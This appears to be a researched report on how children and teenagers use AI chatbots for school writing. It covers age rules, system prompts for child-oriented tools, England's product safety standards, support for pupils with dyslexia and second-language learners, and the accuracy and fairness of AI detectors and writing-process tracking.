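School accounts follow different rules. Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers* reports that Google opened Gemini to school users regardless of age and promised not to train its models on their data. Schools decide whether to turn the app on. A ten-year-old may therefore be able to use Gemini at school in a country where a parent can't turn it on at home.

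Parental consent works only if parents know what their children are doing. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 58% of students aged 12 to 18 said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, while only 30% of parents knew about it. ChatGPT's parental controls have the same weakness, because the parent and the teenager must both agree to link their accounts.

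### An instruction for the wrong age

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* asks companies that use its models in products for minors to add safeguards, and forbids them from processing the personal data of children under 13 unless they have arranged for OpenAI not to retain it. The cheapest way to adapt a model for children is to write a system prompt.

One of the two chatbots in Sørhaug's Norwegian study was called "AI Chatbot That Explains for Children". Its system prompt asked for age-appropriate answers for "kids aged 6-9 years", but the pupils who used it were in grades 6 to 10 (about 11 to 16 years old).

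| Instruction in the prompt | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for "kids aged 6-9 years" | Vocabulary, sentence length, examples | The pupil's real age |
| "Be both educational and entertaining" | Tone | What the teacher wants the pupil to practise |
| "Follow the user's instructions carefully" | How closely the reply matches the request | Whether the request is a good one |

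The age in the prompt seems to have had only a loose effect. Sørhaug thinks it explains why the chatbot proposed story characters aged 10 to 12, though these were too old for the prompt and too young for the thirteen-year-old who had asked. The sample conclusion about *Divergent* discussed anxiety over important life decisions, an unlikely subject for a seven-year-old. A current model would probably follow the age more closely, which would have been worse for these pupils, because a fifteen-year-old would have got explanations written for a child half his age.

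A more serious gap is that the prompt described a reader but didn't mention that the user was a pupil with a text to write. It included an instruction to obey, but none to leave any of the writing to the pupil. When a tenth-grader asked how to begin an argumentative text, the chatbot listed four steps and wrote an example sentence for each, including a fact about plastic in the ocean and a thesis about banning single-use plastics. Correcting the age to 15 would have changed the wording of those sentences, but the chatbot would still have written them.

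The prompt for upper secondary pupils instructed the model to write like a "student assistant" and to be "pedagogical and motivating". Sørhaug points to research suggesting that a chatbot in the role of a peer is more likely to do a student's task than one in the role of a tutor. That may partly explain why the oldest pupils asked for so much text. It can't be the whole explanation, because lower secondary pupils already asked for text more often than elementary pupils did, and both groups had the same chatbot.

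A better prompt for the tenth-graders might read: "The user is about 15 and is writing a persuasive text for a Norwegian lesson. Ask what they want to argue before you suggest anything. Comment on one point at a time. If they want an example, use a different topic." A teacher could write this in a few minutes, and it would address most of the problems in Sørhaug's conversations.

Such instructions worked fairly well for GPT Tutor, but GPT-4o rarely gave hints even when Coyne and colleagues encouraged it to. A school therefore has to test a prompt on the kinds of requests its pupils make, including "just write it for me", and retest it whenever the supplier changes the model.

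Even if the model follows a prompt every time, the prompt can't specify how much help a particular pupil still needs, and it doesn't affect the chatbots that pupils use elsewhere.

### England's standards for school products

If a system prompt can contain the wrong age for a whole school, someone other than the supplier should probably check the product. England has gone some way towards this with the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for developers and suppliers first published in January 2025. The latest update, on 19 January 2026, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, notes that many of the changes reflect what students said in a consultation about AI.

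Under the section on cognitive development, developers should make every effort to prevent "cognitive deskilling", or long-term harm to learners' development. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should prompt learners for their own input, begin with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". Exceptions are allowed in specific cases, such as reviewing what pupils already know.

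Suppose the twelve-year-old who thinks school should start later asks such a product to write her essay. It should first ask her for one reason, rather than give her three reasons and a conclusion. If she can't think of one, it might ask what time of day she finds it hardest to concentrate.

The rules for what a product may show after a pupil's first attempt fit mathematics better than writing. A pupil who has tried an equation can use the full solution to find where they went wrong, and the next equation will be different. If the twelve-year-old writes two weak sentences and the product then shows her a complete essay, she can hand that essay in. It would make more sense to show her an essay on another question, or to comment on her two sentences. The standards also don't define a genuine attempt, and a pupil in a hurry will soon learn how little they need to write.

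Products must also track "cognitive offloading" and report it to teachers. The signs include asking for the full answer, accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of it, and pasting text into an answer box. This could usefully show teachers which pupils keep asking for finished text, which Sørhaug had to collect conversations by hand to find out. But a pupil who drafts in a word processor and pastes in her own paragraph for comments would look as if she were cheating, so a teacher would need to see the text before drawing any conclusion.

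It isn't entirely clear how strictly the standards' section on cognitive development applies to writing tools. The standards sort products by use, and one category is "Research and writing aid", for tools that help with finding topics, summarising research papers and citing sources. The sections on filtering and mental health list this category among those they cover, but the section on cognitive development does not. However, its list is explicitly incomplete and includes "digital assistant", which would cover a chatbot that coaches writers. Elsewhere, the section treats writing aids as a mode where full solutions may be easier to get, so pupils should face an obstacle or need a teacher's approval before switching to it. In a subject that teaches writing, it seems a writing aid should instead make full solutions harder to get.

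Other sections also affect writing lessons. Products should avoid flattery, such as telling a pupil that an idea is brilliant, and should generally avoid phrases such as "I think". They should also detect signs of distress and alert the member of staff responsible for pupils' safety. An alert could save a child in trouble, but a twelve-year-old's story about a lonely boy can contain many of the same signs. The department asks for content filters that take account of context, which is hard to do with fiction.

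The standards are guidance, although they refer to data protection and equality laws that bind suppliers. They require suppliers to support their claims with evidence and to publish a plan for monitoring the effect on children's development, including what they will measure. For a writing chatbot, the measures should include children's unaided writing. Davies suspected in January that many tools already in schools would not meet the new standards. The department is working with the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, so developers are probably still unsure about some of them.

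The standards cover products for use in education, so they don't govern what pupils use at home. A twelve-year-old in England is too young for ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms, and her parents can't switch on Gemini for her supervised account. The only chatbot officially meant for her may be the one at school, which should ask for her first reason before it offers help. At home, if she enters a false date of birth, she can use a chatbot that may help her without asking for a reason first.

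## Pupils with disabilities and pupils writing in a second language

A chatbot that helps only after a pupil writes a first reason may exclude pupils who can think of one but can't write it. A twelve-year-old with dyslexia, which makes reading and spelling unusually hard, may have three good reasons why school should start later but be unable to spell them. A classmate who moved from another country last year may have the same reasons but only be able to write them in another language. To take part, these two pupils may need help that would deprive most young writers of useful practice.

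### A barrier or the skill itself

Assistive technology is a tool that a pupil needs because of a disability. *Speech-to-Text für Schüler:innen mit Lese-Rechtschreibstörung* (Flütsch Keravec, 2026) uses Edyburn's definition, under which such a tool reduces or removes the effects of a disability so that people can live, learn and work more independently. Many people without a disability dictate messages with speech-to-text software, but for a pupil with dyslexia it is assistive technology. A chatbot might also be assistive technology for some tasks.

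At school, the task a tool makes easier may be the one the lesson is meant to teach. A teacher therefore has to decide whether the tool removes a barrier to learning a skill or removes the need to practise that skill.

A ten-year-old girl with dyslexia who dictates an adventure story to a computer still has to decide what happens, in what order, and how to say it, so a school that bans AI has good reason to exempt her dictation. If she wrote by hand, her spelling would probably hide much of her story. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, which reviews the research, reports that children with dyslexia write texts with fewer ideas and a narrower vocabulary than their classmates, but that one study found no difference when the children composed aloud. In a spelling lesson, however, the same software would do the exercise for her.

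A boy in the class, who also has dyslexia, types "the boy he go in the cave and it was drak and he was scard". A chatbot returns "Trembling, the boy crept into the darkness." It has fixed the spelling, as dictation would have, but it has also chosen "trembling" and "crept" and combined three ideas into one sentence, work he needed to try himself.

If the chatbot had returned "The boy went into the cave and it was dark and he was scared", the case would be harder to judge. Flütsch Keravec, following the World Health Organization's classification, treats trouble with grammar and punctuation as much a part of dyslexia as trouble with spelling. Changing "he go" to "went" removes an effect of the disability, but it also does for the boy something that schools teach every ten-year-old to do. The sentence is still recognisably his, though, and a teacher could reasonably allow the correction in a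 lesson on plot. Speech software that uses an LLM could make the same changes to the girl's sentences as it types, so a teacher who allows dictation should check that the program types what the child said.

Fuster Rabella goes further and suggests that AI could take over spelling, punctuation, typing and even sentence construction. This might end the frustration that puts weak transcribers off writing, and he expects pupils with dyslexia to benefit most. But he also warns that learners often clarify their ideas while they turn them into sentences. If AI constructed the sentences, the boy would lose that chance, and dyslexia is no reason to think he needs it less than his classmates do.

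### What dictation does for pupils with dyslexia

Flütsch Keravec studied 36 Swiss fifth-graders (about 10 or 11 years old) with dyslexia, who dictated texts in their ordinary writing lessons for 18 weeks. She compared their dictated and handwritten texts at the beginning and end. She measured accuracy as the share of neighbouring word pairs without a mistake, including mistakes in punctuation.

| | Words, before | Words, after 18 weeks | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after 18 weeks |
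|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33 | 34 | 44% | 47% |
| Dictated | 52 | 74 | 83% | 81% |

These differences are large, but the accuracy gain partly measures how well the software spells. The comparison did not cover ideas or organisation, so it can't show whether the children told better stories.

Dictating also did not seem to teach them to write. The 36 pupils were one group in a larger experiment, *Speech-to-Text Technology for Students with Dyslexia*, which divided 118 fifth-graders into two experimental groups and a control group. Changes in text quality, text length, fluency and motivation over the 18 weeks did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few children in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss. This is still an acceptable result for assistive technology, which can be useful without improving a child's unaided writing.

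The National Center on Educational Outcomes' *Speech-to-Text* (2021), an American review of six studies, describes an experiment in which secondary pupils with learning disabilities wrote better essays with speech-to-text than by hand, while pupils without disabilities wrote equally good essays either way. This is the pattern one would expect if speech-to-text removed a barrier and did nothing else. Among the youngest writers, however, dictation tends to improve texts whether or not the pupil has a disability.

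Teaching explicit writing strategies improves the writing of pupils with learning disabilities more than dictation does. Gillespie and Graham (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Interventions for Students With Learning Disabilities*, combined 43 studies and found effect sizes for writing quality of 1.09 for strategy teaching and 0.55 for dictation. The average pupil who learned strategies therefore did better than about 86% of those who didn't, and the average pupil who dictated did better than about 71% of those who didn't. Pupils can also use strategies when dictation equipment isn't available.

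At the end of the Swiss study, 48% of the pupils preferred handwriting, 21% preferred dictation and the rest liked both equally, although more than three times as many reported good feelings about dictating as bad ones. The preference figures cover all 42 children who started, but the text analysis excludes four who typed instead of dictating. To dictate one sentence, a child had to think of it, switch the microphone on, speak, switch it off, add the punctuation and check the result. The software often transcribed their words wrongly. Kraft, Wengelin and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling speech-to-text transcription processes in children*, studied 28 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 13 and found that dictating takes a lot of working memory. Dictation went better when pupils dictated more than one word at a time and used the keyboard as well.

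Other pupils can also hear everything a child dictates. In *Speech as a writing tool*, a study of Norwegian lower secondary pupils (about 13 to 16 years old), participants described speech recognition as disruptive and embarrassing in a full classroom. Weak writers also could not rely on it for correct spelling and sentence structure. Flütsch Keravec collected her data in 2022 and 2023 and calls her results a snapshot. Speech recognition has improved since then, but better software will do less about the embarrassment than about the errors.

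### Chatbots for pupils with dyslexia

There is much less evidence on LLMs than on dictation for these pupils. Fuster Rabella expects them to gain most from AI, but bases this on dictation research, in which the child composed every sentence. That research therefore gives more support to an AI that spells for the boy in the cave story than to one that rewrites his sentences. Another reason for caution is that a 2024 study of struggling writers, cited in *The Crutch or the Ceiling* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI's feedback varied in quality and did not always suit the individual pupil.

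A good trial would end with every pupil dictating a story without the chatbot. A handwritten story would be a less fair test, because for a pupil who struggles with spelling it would mostly measure spelling. If pupils who had used the chatbot then told better-structured stories than those who had only dictated, the chatbot would have taught them something about structuring a story.

### A writing tool in Korean classrooms

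Pupils writing in a second language often need help with the same skill they are being taught. A translation tool lets a newly arrived pupil show what they know about Rome in a history lesson, but in an English lesson it does the exercise for them. These pupils have an extra reason to be careful with AI, because some detectors have wrongly flagged second-language writing as AI-generated.

The most detailed school study of LLMs and second-language writers is *When Scaffolding Breaks*, which covers six English classes at a public middle school in South Korea. All 157 eighth-graders (13 or 14 years old) could use a tool called WriteAid, and 133 agreed to share their data. Most were beginners who struggled to write a full English sentence. They did two assignments in 2024, each taking about five lessons over three weeks. One was to write 100 words about interesting places in their town using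 object relative pronouns (as in "the park that I like"), which they had just learned.

The researchers designed WriteAid with the pupils' teacher. It had separate tabs for reading a sample essay, building sentences with the AI, asking questions about words and grammar, and checking grammar. Pupils could write in Korean, English or a mixture. At the teacher's request, the system prompt instructed the model not to give answers. The model had to guide the pupil one step at a time, choosing among six kinds of scaffolding, such as hints, questions and explanations.

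Two or three weeks after each assignment, pupils wrote about the same topic without help from the teacher or AI. The researchers used the marks to sort the pupils into three groups, and read a sample of messages from five pupils in each.

| | Highest marks | Middle | Lowest marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled messages asking the AI to correct a sentence | 11.9% | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| Confused or annoyed messages per session, in the sample | 3.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
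| Share of sentences built with the AI that pupils reproduced correctly in the later test | 65.8% | 37.8% | 14.0% |

With WriteAid, even the lowest group produced mostly correct sentences (86.2%), but those pupils could reproduce only about one in seven of them a few weeks later. The study's design weakens this contrast. The groups were formed from marks on the test itself, and remembering more correct sentences raised a pupil's mark, so some of the gap was bound to appear. The test also repeated the topic, so it partly measured memory. No class worked without WriteAid, so the study cannot show how much the weakest pupils would have retained from ordinary lessons.

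In a lesson on relative pronouns, pupils in the top group often asked WriteAid for a single word (25.3% of their messages). The lowest group more often asked it to write all or part of a sentence (23.1%), which was the skill being taught. Not knowing a word was only a barrier to practising that skill, but WriteAid treated both requests in much the same way. One strong pupil asked for the English word for a peak and got a hint. Weaker pupils got step-by-step guidance, repeatedly answered "I don't know", and became more frustrated as the lesson went on, with one message reading "I don't get it. You do it."

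The tool also made mistakes that a Korean teacher would probably have caught. Korean sentences can leave out the subject, which English generally requires, so the model sometimes misread what a pupil meant. When a pupil asked it to add the required pronoun to "I want to introduce Poeun art hole", it produced "I want to introduce a place that is Poeun art hole" without explaining that the pronoun didn't belong there.

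The researchers conclude that refusing to give answers can be counterproductive for weak, unmotivated pupils who are short of time. This is a serious objection to the advice that children's chatbots should only ask questions, and to England's rule that products should begin with hints. A beginner with ten minutes left may learn more from seeing one correct sentence and then writing another with a different place in it, an exercise a teacher might set. The study didn't test this, but it fits the findings of the adult experiments on learning from examples.

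### Old and new models in Hong Kong

Susanto and colleagues studied what happens when pupils write with a more capable model. They collected texts by 90 secondary pupils in Hong Kong (about 12 to 18 years old) who were learning English. Of these, 44 wrote stories in 2022 with early models such as GPT-2, which could add one or a few sentences at a time. The other 46 later wrote feature articles with models such as GPT-4, which can write the whole article. Each pupil attended a two-hour workshop, had up to two weeks to finish, and coloured the passages that came from AI. Two markers scored the texts for content, language and organisation, using the marking scheme of Hong Kong's school-leaving exam.

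About a fifth of the pupils in both groups got high marks. Among lower-scoring pupils, the newer models made a large difference, and the weakest texts written with them often scored nearly twice as high as the weakest written with older models. The gain was largest in content, then organisation, then language. But the texts written with newer models also contained more AI writing. Across all the texts, those with a larger share of AI writing tended to get lower marks from human markers and higher scores on automatic formulas that reward long words and sentences. The texts also became more uniformly cheerful.

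The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure learning. The two groups were different pupils writing in different genres, and it is hard to compare a story with an article. The researchers ranked pupils by the marks on their AI-assisted texts, so "weak writers" means pupils whose assisted texts scored badly, however well they could write alone. The paper dates the newer-model phase to between December 2022 and June 2023, but its list of newer models includes Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024. The finding that newer models raise the lowest marks is still plausible, because a weak writer has less to get wrong when a model can write a whole article. For the same reason, the marks can't show whether anyone became a better writer.

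### Younger pupils and GPT-4's comments

Wolf and Suhan (2025), in *Language Assessment and Learning through AI Technology*, describe a prototype they built that uses GPT-4 to comment on the writing of young English learners. It is meant for children who might take TOEFL Junior, an English test for younger pupils. Their small study looked at how the children used the comments, so it is more an early check of the tool's design than a test of its effects.

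In a larger 2026 study of a similar tool, *Exploring K-12 Multilingual Learners' Use and Perceptions of an AI Writing Feedback Tool*, 246 multilingual pupils in grades 4 to 9 (about 9 to 15 years old) in Hong Kong, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States wrote arguments with GPT-4o. They planned with the chatbot, drafted alone, got comments and then revised. Their revised drafts were generally longer and scored higher. However, GPT-4o both wrote the comments and helped to rate the drafts, so the ratings may well be biased towards drafts revised to follow its advice. The pupils sent an average of about six messages, mostly about grammar, and rated the tool highly. In Gok Acan and Liman Kaban's Istanbul study, fifth-graders liked ChatGPT's speed and clarity but found its comments less detailed and less warm than their teacher's.

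### The argument from fairness

Families with money can pay a tutor to go through a child's draft, while other children depend on their parents, who may not speak the school's language. A chatbot costs little or nothing and can explain a mistake in Korean or Turkish. Without software, pupils with disabilities have often dictated their writing to an adult. In one study, American high school pupils with learning disabilities preferred using software to dictating to an adult.

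The evidence on finished work supports the argument. The Korean teacher said the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils used to be very wide, and that with WriteAid many more pupils completed their tasks and reached a middling level. The lowest marks in Hong Kong also rose. But families hire tutors so that their children will learn to write better without help, and the Korean results are discouraging on that point, because the pupils who most needed practice in building sentences asked the AI for sentences most often.

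*When Scaffolding Breaks* concludes that LLM support can widen the gap between strong and weak pupils, but it had no comparison class, so its data can't establish this. In Soomro's trial of an AI writing aid and Jansen's experiment with AI comments, weaker secondary pupils gained more than stronger ones. AI comments on a text the pupil has already written seem safer for weak writers than writing the text with the AI, though Jansen's experiment didn't test how well pupils write without help.

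Pupils who write good prompts may get more out of a chatbot, which would replace one gap between pupils with another. Fuster Rabella raises this worry but expects it to fade as models get better at handling vague requests. That would help weak writers get a usable reply, but it would also make it easier for them to get a finished text, which already takes only a simple prompt.

A tutor gives a child extra adult attention, but the AI in the Korean classrooms may have taken some attention away. The teacher had more time to walk around, but in every lesson the researchers observed, four or five of the 26 pupils took up most of it with their questions. Quiet pupils asked the teacher even less than before, and classmates helped each other less. The teacher used to stop the class for a short explanation when several pupils asked about the same thing, but found common problems harder to notice once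 some of those questions went to the chatbot.

The researchers want a screen that shows the teacher, during the lesson, which pupils are relying too heavily on the AI. This would be worth building before a more capable chatbot. A pupil who has typed "I don't know" five times in a row needs the teacher's help, but the teachers in those lessons didn't know when this was happening.

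## Whose writing it is, and how a school can tell

The teacher in the Korean classrooms could at least walk around while the pupils wrote. A teacher who collects homework sees only the finished text and has to judge from that who wrote it.

For school purposes, a pupil is the author of a text if the pupil decided what it says, in what order and in what words. A ten-year-old with dyslexia who dictates a story is therefore its author, even though the computer does the spelling, while a pupil who copies out a chatbot's story by hand is not. Much schoolwork falls in between, and did so before chatbots, because parents, tutors and friends have always helped with homework.

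People who ask whether a pupil really wrote an essay may have any of three concerns. The first is cheating, which means breaking a rule. The second is lost evidence, when the teacher can no longer see what the pupil can do. The third is lost voice, when pupils' texts become more alike because the same program helped to write them. A use of AI can raise one of these concerns without the others.

| Use of AI | Is it cheating? | What the teacher can no longer see | Effect on the pupil's voice |
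|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Rarely, unless the task tests them | Spelling and grammar | Small, if the tool leaves the wording alone |
| Supplies the outline; the pupil writes the sentences | Depends on the rule, which teachers may not have stated | Planning | Essays may share a structure |
| Translates a draft the pupil wrote in Turkish | Usually in an English lesson, often not in history | The pupil's English, but not their ideas | The ideas stay the pupil's, the wording doesn't |
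| Rewrites the pupil's draft to "sound better" | Depends on the rule | Sentence-building and revision | Large |
| Writes an essay for the class to criticise | No | Nothing, if the teacher marks the criticism | None |

Only the cheating column depends on the school's rules. If a school allowed every use of AI, no use would count as cheating, but its teachers still wouldn't know which students can plan an essay.

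### Rules that leave out the hard cases

American teachers get little help in drawing these lines. *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026), a September review of state policies by the non-profit education news organisation Chalkbeat, reports that at least 13 states have passed laws on AI in education, most of which direct state agencies and school districts to write their own guidance. About three in four states have published guidance, but few of these documents offer concrete steps against cheating. They give more space to AI literacy (knowing how AI systems work, when to use them and how to judge what they produce) and to ways AI can save teachers time. The states also have no agreed definition of cheating, and only some say whether a pupil may use AI to outline or copy-edit an essay.

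Paige Wyatt, a high school English teacher interviewed by Chalkbeat, spent her own money on detection tools because so many of her pupils handed in AI-generated text. Some had clearly pasted in Google's AI summaries. She wanted workshops for teachers and pupils, and real consequences for cheating. She left teaching last year, partly because of AI.

The states have some excuse for being vague, because the same help can be harmless in one lesson and defeat the purpose of another. But they could tell schools to write the rule on each assignment, and give them examples. For the essay on school starting times, the rule might read: "You may use a spell checker. Think of the reasons and plan the essay yourself. Do not ask a chatbot for sentences."

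A school with a clear rule still needs a way to check whether pupils follow it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written.

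### When a finished essay stopped proving skill

A fluent, well-organised essay used to be fairly good evidence that the pupil, or someone at home, could write well. Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don’t Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it* (2023) reported an early test of whether this still held. Michael Horn and Daniel Curtis took three writing assignments for each grade from 4 to 12 (about 9 to 18 years old) and asked ChatGPT to answer in the voice of a pupil in that grade. A professional grading service marked the 27 essays.

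ChatGPT earned passing marks for every type of essay in every grade. It did best on assignments for younger pupils, and in the upper grades it performed like a B or C student. All 27 essays met or exceeded the standard for language and for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. A sixth-grade guide to buying fish scored 94%.

Its weakest area was developing ideas. Its five lowest grades, all D+, came from assignments on long literary works. A confession by Puck, from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, written for an eighth-grade assignment, scored 69%, and the grader complained that it credited Puck with things Oberon does in the play.

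Three essays per grade is a small test, but it used ChatGPT's first answers unedited, so a determined pupil could have done better. In 2023, a teacher who knew the play might still have been suspicious of Puck's confession. Current models make few of the mistakes about the play that might have shown a chatbot wrote the essay.

### How detectors work

An AI detector estimates from a finished text whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. After "We were starving after the match, so we bought some", a language model would give "chips" a much higher probability than "cabbages". AI-generated text tends to contain many high-probability words, so these detectors count a long run of them as a sign of AI. Researchers call the average unpredictability of the words perplexity, and its variation across the text burstiness. Other detectors are classifiers,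 programs that developers train on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart.

Both methods can raise a false alarm, by labelling a human text as AI, or make a miss, by labelling an AI text as human. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, can't show the teacher a source the pupil copied. A pupil who receives a false alarm therefore has no evidence to dispute.

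The best commercial detectors now make few errors on the texts that researchers have tried. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that established authors had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI wrote from a simple request, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate. A pupil could give an AI five old essays to imitate in the same way.

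Professional writers wrote these passages, which were about 500 words long. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study in which all three detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Many seven-year-olds write pieces that short.

Free detectors can be much worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study, reports that open-source detectors labelled up to 78% of human-written texts as AI-generated.

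### Second-language writers and polished drafts

The best-known evidence that AI detectors can be unfair comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by second-language writers for the TOEFL English exam. Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays less likely to be flagged as AI. Second-language writers tend to choose words they are sure of, and a detector that measures predictability can mistake the result for AI writing.

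The better detectors seem to have overcome this problem, at least for adults. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on applicants' essays written before ChatGPT's release. At the strictest settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise finds that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against second-language writers.

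But the false alarm rate depends on which detector a school uses. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic papers that second-language writers had drafted before ChatGPT. The rate ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors.

There is much less evidence on pupils. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors, all open-source, on essays from American grades 8 to 12 (about 13 to 18 years old). The strongest detector scored lower on essays by pupils still learning English (0.77 against 0.85 on one measure). The paper is inconsistent about what that measure counts, so the gap is only weak evidence of unfairness.

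Drafts that pupils polish with AI are even harder to judge. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model polish the prose of published research abstracts. GPTZero and Pangram flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. After the researchers ran AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

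If the same held for school essays, a pupil who wrote her own argument and asked a chatbot to smooth it would be in more danger than one who had a chatbot write everything and then disguised it, even though the first pupil may have broken no rule. However, the AI in the study could rewrite quite freely, so the results don't show what happens when a tool corrects only spelling.

Relying on teachers' own judgment isn't safer. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have identified the AI one about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A teacher with a vague suspicion might mark a pupil down in the same way without ever raising it with them.

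### What a flag means in a pile of 150 essays

A teacher can't work out how likely it is that a particular pupil cheated from a detector's error rates alone, because the likelihood also depends on how many pupils used AI. Suppose a teacher collects 150 essays from five classes of 30.

It is uncertain how many of the essays a chatbot wrote. In the Common Sense Media survey, about 17% of American teenagers said they hand in AI answers unchanged, though presumably not every time. *4 Steps To Prevent AI Writing Schools and Universities Should Take* (Ofgang, 2026) describes a Virginia Tech study in which nearly half of 77 students had AI write their whole essay. The table below assumes 20% in most rows. The other rates are also assumptions, chosen to be close to rates researchers have measured.

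| Situation | AI essays | Caught | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% use AI; detector catches 90%, false alarms 1% | 30 | 27 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Same, but false alarms 4% | 30 | 27 | 4.8 | 15% |
| Only 4% use AI; catches 90%, false alarms 4% | 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 52% |
| 20% use AI and disguise it; catches 4%, false alarms 1% | 30 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 20% use AI, all write in a second language; catches 90%, false alarms 61% | 30 | 27 | 73.2 | 73% |

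In the first row, the teacher gets 28 flags, and on average about one of them is false. The teacher can't tell which one from the score. Over 20 essays a year, that makes about 24 false flags. These probably won't be spread evenly across the class, because a detector that reacts to a particular style will keep flagging the pupils who write in it.

The detector in the third row is the same as in the second, but more than half of its flags are wrong because so few pupils used AI. A teacher with an honest class therefore has the most reason to doubt a flag. Schnell makes the related point that a score such as "98% AI-generated" does not show who wrote the essay or under what conditions, whether it is read as the chance that the pupil used AI or as the share of the text that looks like AI.

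Half of the ten largest American school districts discourage the use of AI detectors, according to Chalkbeat. That seems wise for essays that count towards a grade. A good commercial detector could still give a teacher a reason to look more closely at an older pupil's essay, provided the teacher knows the detector's error rates and doesn't treat its result as proof.

### Recording how pupils write

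Process tracking gives teachers something more concrete to look at. EdSurge (2024), an education news site, reported that some teachers ask pupils to share a document's Google Docs version history, and others use browser extensions made for tracking. Many chose these methods because they feared that detector errors would lead to false accusations against pupils.

Grammarly's Authorship tool colours text according to whether the pupil typed it, copied it from a source or generated it with AI, and can replay the writing of the whole assignment. Mills, in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, largely welcomed an early version. As she understood it, the tool did not rely on statistical detection. A wrongly accused pupil could show the teacher a record of an hour of false starts, which is much better evidence than a second detector's result.

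A pupil can still read a chatbot's essay off a phone and type it in. The replay would show sentences typed in order with few changes, but a pupil who plans on paper and then types a clean copy would leave a similar record.

The main objection to process tracking is that it is surveillance. Watkins, in *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, imagines a writer who is embarrassed about spelling and so sticks to simple words while being watched. A child who did this might call a dragon "sad" instead of "frightened", and would miss the chance to try a word they can't yet spell, which is part of learning to write.

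Mills would let students decide whether to share their reports. Potkalitsky, in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, thinks even this could make surveillance seem normal. Consent is also hard to give freely, since a student who refuses may look guilty.

The available evidence on how students feel about keystroke logging comes from adults. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) summarises research on an introductory university programming course that required software to log every keystroke. Most students viewed the software positively, and some forgot it was there. A small share found it invasive, and the main harm was anxiety. But a thirteen-year-old's abandoned sentences about her parents may be private in a way that program code rarely is.

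Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, proposes using the record of how an essay was written to start conversations about writing, instead of moving essays into supervised lessons. Karr and colleagues also recommend looking at drafts, revision history and the writer's own explanation. A teacher could ask a pupil why one reason comes before another, or what they cut. Three-minute conversations with 150 pupils would take seven and a half hours, so a teacher could probably do this only for essays that raise doubts. A pupil who is shy or new to the language may also explain their own essay badly.

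### Whether assisted texts grow alike

A school can detect a loss of individual voice only by comparing many texts. Most experiments on this have tested adults. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, people who wrote argumentative essays with an AI model produced essays that were more alike. In another, ideas from AI made individual stories better but also more similar to one another.

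In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college in three ways, and another model scored the results. Quality rose sharply, and the variation in how well the essays held together fell by 68% to 78%. When the model was simply asked to improve the essay, scores rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale for the weakest third and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the strongest third.

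If all thirty essays were coherent, teachers could no longer tell which pupils had needed help making them so, though few would mind the coherence. The 34 essays with the most original structure also became more conventional, with their scores falling from 2.86 to 2.05.

Other features became more varied, including the range of viewpoints. The effect also depended on the instruction: asking the AI to "improve" the essay made the depth of argument more uniform, while asking for stronger arguments and counterarguments made it more varied. The researchers wrote these instructions themselves and pasted in whole essays, so the study shows what happens when students hand over a finished draft and accept whatever comes back.

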